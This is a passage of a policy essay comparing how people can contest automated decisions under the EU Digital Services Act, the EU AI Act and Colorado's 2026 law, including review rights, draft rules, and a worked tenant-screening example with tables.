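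Individuals are unlikely to see such patterns. Cohen and Suzor argue that affected people need to organise, because the design of a system can hide its failures and groups can pool expertise and resources. The Slovak association digiQ did this by submitting batches of posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. Most were in Slovak and had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. Reviewers found the platform had broken its own hate speech policy in 84% of the digiQ cases they could examine. This is good reason to suspect that moderation in Slovak is weak.

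In March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe sent these cases, and others from Polish and Belgian groups, to the Commission and national regulators for their second report on systemic risks. Under Article 35, one way for platforms to reduce these risks is to carry out the rulings of outside bodies, so a regulator could treat a platform's refusals to do so as evidence against it. The preliminary finding against Meta came about two weeks after the report on scams, but nothing published shows that the appeals led to it. BEUC, a consumer organisation, had separately given the Commission evidence and asked it to speed up its investigation.

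No platform is yet publicly known to have changed a rule or a filter because of rulings under Article 21. Individual posts often stay up even after a ruling that they should come down. After a Champions League match in March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe ruled against Meta on all 20 racist Instagram comments it reviewed, but several remained online.

An older case shows that an appeal can lead a company to fix its moderation system. In 2020 Instagram's software deleted a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review a small number of its decisions, ruled against the removal in January 2021 and recommended better detection of such posts. Meta then improved its software to recognise when posts are about breast cancer. The Board had an advantage over the bodies under Article 21 because Meta has committed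 to following the Board's rulings on individual posts and responding publicly to its wider recommendations.

Regulators could require a similar response to patterns in outside rulings. The digiQ cases can't show how common the failure is, since the association chose which posts to dispute. To find out, the Commission could have independent reviewers check a random sample of Slovak posts that users had reported and a platform had left up, as Medicare could do with unappealed denials. If many of those decisions were wrong, the platform would have to change its filter or hire more Slovak-speaking moderators, then repeat the test. The Commission could consider this in its evaluation of the Act, which it opened for comment on 4 December 2026. The evaluation covers both internal complaints and outside dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law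 amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

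## Colorado's change from impact assessments to review on request

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, that would have made companies assess their systems for discrimination every year. From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado who lose a job, a loan or a home partly because of software will be able to ask for a review. The company that made the decision will carry out the review, whereas in the EU a user can go to an outside body when a platform refuses to restore a post.

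### Why the 2024 law never took effect

The 2024 law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about such things as jobs, housing and credit. Companies using them had to run a risk management programme and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any major change. It had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discriminating, and the attorney general could demand a copy. Like Canada's, the assessment had no pass mark, so a poor result would not by itself have stopped a company from using the system.

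People would also have had a right to learn the reasons for an adverse decision, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature kept a version of this review on request in the 2026 law but dropped the risk programmes, the assessments and the duty of care, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

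When Polis signed the first law, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and called for amendments. He soon set up a working group to propose them. Businesses objected that the law was too complex and burdensome. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes how the group's draft replaced detailed governance duties with notices, explanations and human review. By then the law's start date had been postponed to 30 June 2026.

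The AI developer xAI also sued to block the law. The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and a federal court ordered him not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. As it stood in May 2026, the order also covered any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Both houses then passed the replacement law by overwhelming majorities.

Consumer groups were less satisfied. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined two other groups in asking the state to use its rules to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text".

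Colorado's first law never took effect, so there is no evidence of what its assessments would have cost or found. The business complaint is plausible for a company with dozens of systems, and a self-written assessment can be little more than paperwork. But Amsterdam's tests found a bias that no single applicant could have seen, and Colorado gave up the chance to learn whether its companies would find similar faults.

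### Rules due by the day the law begins

The new law leaves much of its detail to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. His department, the Colorado Department of Law, published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. It promised a revision by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), but the interim draft is dated 6 October. A public hearing followed on 26 October.

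The statute does not require the rules to be finished before it takes effect. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, advises companies that the law's main duties will apply whether or not the rules are finished, but Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) suggests that the law will start on time only if they are.

Business groups want more time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise neither binds the department nor defines those violations. The vagueness also hurts affected people, because they can't tell whether anyone will pursue an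 ordinary breach.

### Which decisions count

The law covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. An output has material influence if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a choice. The law may still apply when a person makes the final decision. California's rules, which also start on 1 January, are narrower. They cover only tools that decide without real human involvement, and they exempt many smaller businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

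In August the Colorado department asked for comments on two tests for what counts as trivial. Under the first, only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect would have counted. The department chose the second, which, according to Byte Back, treats any factor that is not substantial as trivial. This test seems to cover fewer decisions than the statute does, because a score can change the outcome of a close decision without being a substantial part of it.

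The October draft partly compensates by presuming that an output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence, such as proof that its staff independently reviewed substantial other information.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it applies even when a manager agrees with the software for independent reasons. That will sometimes happen, but the company has the evidence of how its manager decided and the affected person has none, so it makes sense for the company to prove its case. The research in Allegheny County also showed that agreement with a score reveals little about whether anyone checked it.

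A more serious weakness of the presumption is that a company may send no notice if it believes it can rebut it, and nobody will test its evidence unless the attorney general investigates. New York's hiring law has the same problem, since outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also has wide exemptions. It excludes content moderation and some fraud prevention, covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, and largely exempts health insurers. An Uber driver working as a contractor, a photographer whose post a platform removed, and a patient in Gene Lokken's position would probably all have to rely on other laws.

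Technology companies wanted further changes to the rules. CCIA (2026), one of their trade associations, warned that applying the review right to routine matters would "overwhelm any realistic compliance regime" and leave less time for people with serious complaints. The concern about volume is fair, but the statute already excludes routine decisions that don't affect someone's access, pay or price.

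### A tenant asks for a review

In one example from the department's August draft, a property company uses software to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent. The software rates one tenant as unlikely to pay, and the company decides not to renew her lease. Her file lists breaches of her rental agreement but does not mention that investigations cleared her of some of them.

The table shows the deadlines in the August draft, assuming the company uses all the time allowed and the tenant makes each request immediately.

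| Step | Latest day after the decision | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company explains the decision | 30 | It decides the software had no material influence and sends nothing |
| Company answers her request for data | 75 | The data are accurate as far as they go, but incomplete |
| Company answers her request for review | 120 | It claims that a review is not commercially reasonable |
| Attorney general acts | No deadline | He has other priorities, or lets the company correct the breach late |

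Before the decision, the company only has to post a prominent notice that it uses such software. Afterwards, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to find out more about the software and its data.

The statute doesn't expressly require the company to give its reasons. The August draft adds that duty and rules out vague answers such as "internal standards or policies", but it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. If the company told the tenant only that the reason was her "rental history", she wouldn't know to look for the missing findings.

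She could find them by requesting her data. The August draft requires the company to give her all the information about her that the software used, including her score, and to name each source. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only categories of source, arguing that tracing each item may be impossible and that revealing scores could help fraudsters. The fraud argument is somewhat persuasive for scores, but the names of sources are more useful to the tenant, because if a data broker supplied the incomplete record, the next landlord may buy it too.

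The tenant can correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores". Under the August draft, her word would be enough to establish that a fact is wrong if the company got it from someone else and has no documents to support it. This protection is valuable for anyone disputing a broker's file, but it may not help this tenant, because the breaches really were reported and she needs someone to consider the later findings that cleared her.

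If the company decides 60 days before the tenant's lease ends, the review could finish 60 days after she has had to leave. She could save 45 days by requesting the data and the review together, but she would be requesting the review before she knew what was wrong. The August draft would suspend the decision during a review "where possible". The statute doesn't mention suspension, which may matter more to a tenant than any other part of the process.

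### What counts as meaningful review

The statute defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

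The duty to consider primary evidence is the most useful part because it requires the reviewer to look at the investigation findings. A reviewer who looked only at the score would probably repeat the mistake. The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to enforce, because a low override rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is deferring to the software.

The definition doesn't guarantee the reviewer enough time, require the company to check whether its reviewers catch errors, or bar the person who made the original decision from reviewing it. The August draft would require a different reviewer "whenever feasible", protect reviewers from retaliation and prohibit them from using automated tools to help. Companies would have to record when each review took place, the evidence available and the reviewer's reasons for the decision. An investigator could use the recorded times to spot reviews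 too short to be real.

Crenshaw considers this too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override. But the statute also sets conditions on the evidence and on information about the system, and it bars that person from deferring to the system.

The August draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. This is a poor test, because a reviewer who overturned decisions at random would often pass it.

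### Reviews that companies can refuse

A company must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute doesn't define. The August draft lists factors such as the size of the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost of a review and the company's capacity. The company has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that a review is reasonable, and it applies this presumption to the tenant's case.

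The company can overcome the presumption by showing that a review could not change the outcome. In many cases it can't know that without doing the review. It would be safer to allow this only where the law requires the result.

Another example in the draft seems to fall short of the statute. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked as intended and that her credit score was below the limit. Under the draft, this counts as meaningful review even though the reviewer never looks at the underlying evidence. But the credit score could be wrong, and the statute directs reviewers to consider primary evidence where it is available. A store card may justify only a quick check, but the department could openly call that a limited review.

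### If the company ignores her

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, as under the 2024 law. The tenant can complain to him but can't use the law to sue. If he thinks the company can correct a breach, he must normally give it 60 days to do so, unless the breach was knowing or repeated. A company that refused her a review could therefore offer one months later, after someone else had moved into the home.

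The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, and a few well-chosen cases may influence many companies. But with so few people, the department is unlikely to look into most individual complaints.

The tenant keeps any rights she has under other laws. If the software illegally discriminated against her, she may be able to sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and a court would divide the fault between the property company and the developer. The new law also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer can't pass that risk to its customers by contract. Her complaint is that the file was incomplete, which may not involve discrimination.

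EPIC and its partners told the department in October that the draft rules were a positive step but would still let companies avoid responsibility.

### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on the October draft, master's student Kerry Thornhill sets out three things a person must be able to do: identify the grounds of a decision, investigate what may be wrong with them, and put an objection to someone who can change the outcome. Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information". If she knew the employer had recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she could check the record, ask whether the employer had applied the requirement properly, or question what it inferred from her history.

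An explanation is only the company's account of its decision. If the company tells the tenant that it refused her because of two breaches, she can test that only by seeing the entries that record them, with their dates, their source and the results of any investigation. An explanation can accurately describe how the software reached its result and still repeat false information. It can also be a plausible story that a person or a language model produced afterwards. The only way to tell is to check records from the time of the decision, which Thornhill wants companies to keep.

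Explainable AI, models or methods that show how inputs lead to an output, solves only part of this problem. Amsterdam's explainable model did not settle whether the city should score applicants at all. An explainable model also doesn't give people a reviewer to complain to. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A property company may know exactly why the software gave a tenant a low score and still have no good reason to end her lease because of it.

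A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. The EU's highest court accepts such explanations, and they are often the easiest to understand, but they can hide an error. Suppose the software starts each tenant at 100 points, subtracts 15 for each breach and 10 for each late payment, and recommends renewal at 70 or more. The tenant's file shows one late payment and two breaches, one of which an investigation cleared.

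| Change to her file | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 | Refuse |
| One fewer late payment | 100 − 30 = 70 | Renew |
| One fewer breach | 100 − 15 − 10 = 75 | Renew |

If the software reported only the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, she would learn that one fewer late payment would have saved her lease. This is true, but she did pay late, so she may conclude that she has nothing to dispute. The mistake is in the breaches, which this explanation omits. A list of every factor and its value would reveal it.

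Even a full list of counterfactuals is based on the existing scoring rule. Changing the inputs one at a time won't show that a late payment should lower the score by 5 points, or that the software ignores ten years of good tenancy. People need a way to challenge the rule as well as the facts, but that is difficult for a tenant who can see only her own file.

### Assessment, complaint and explanation in the EU

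The EU's AI Act combines duties before use with rights afterwards. Article 27 requires certain organizations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must identify who may be affected and how, plan human oversight, and decide what to do if harm occurs, including how to handle complaints. They must then notify a regulator of the results. Like Colorado's 2024 law, Article 27 does not prohibit the use of a system because of any particular assessment result.

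Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a regulator. The regulator must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the complainant isn't entitled to a new decision. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies even if a person made the final decision, but it doesn't include a right to have someone reconsider that decision.

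| | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Risk programme and yearly assessment | Public notice | Assessment by some deployers |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons and correction of data | Description within 30 days and correction of data | Explanation on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Not in these articles |
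| Starts | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 | Assessment 2 December 2027; complaint and explanation 2 August 2026 |

The EU postponed the assessments and the logging duty in Article 12 in July 2026. For 16 months, Europeans can therefore ask for explanations of systems that no one yet has to assess. They can also complain that a company has breached its duties, but most of the duties on high-risk systems have not begun.

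The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include private renting. A European tenant could ask for an explanation if the landlord's software counted as assessing her creditworthiness, and a tool that predicts unpaid rent arguably does. To get a human review, she would have to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision was fully automated.

### What changes when duties come after the decision

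A company that assesses its system before use can protect people who would never complain, including those who don't know that software affected them. It can also compare the system's results across groups, which a rejected tenant can't do. Colorado's new law still requires developers to tell their customers about a system's known risks and limitations, but the companies that use these systems no longer have to test whether they discriminate against their own tenants or applicants.

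Review gives people attention to their own case. No impact assessment could have predicted that one tenant's file would leave out the findings that cleared her. The 2024 law would also have given her an appeal, so this advantage of review over assessment does not come from the change of law. The new law adds a definition of what the reviewer must do, backed by a duty to keep records of compliance for three years.

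What review can achieve depends on how many people ask for it. Suppose a screening tool wrongly refuses 1,000 tenants. At the 9.3% correction rate of Medicare Advantage appeals, reviewers would correct 93 of the refusals. An assessment would help tenants only if the company acted on it, and it would help more of them than review if the company fixed a fault behind at least 94 of the refusals.

Colorado could get more from each review with little extra work. When a reviewer finds that the software ignores cleared breaches, every other tenant with a cleared breach has the same error in their file, and the company could find them with a simple search. The statute doesn't require that search. It also doesn't require companies to report how many people they refused, how many asked for a review and how many won, so nobody will be able to calculate a correction rate. The attorney general must report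 to the legislature each January from 2028, but only on his own enforcement, and that duty expires in 2030 after two reports.
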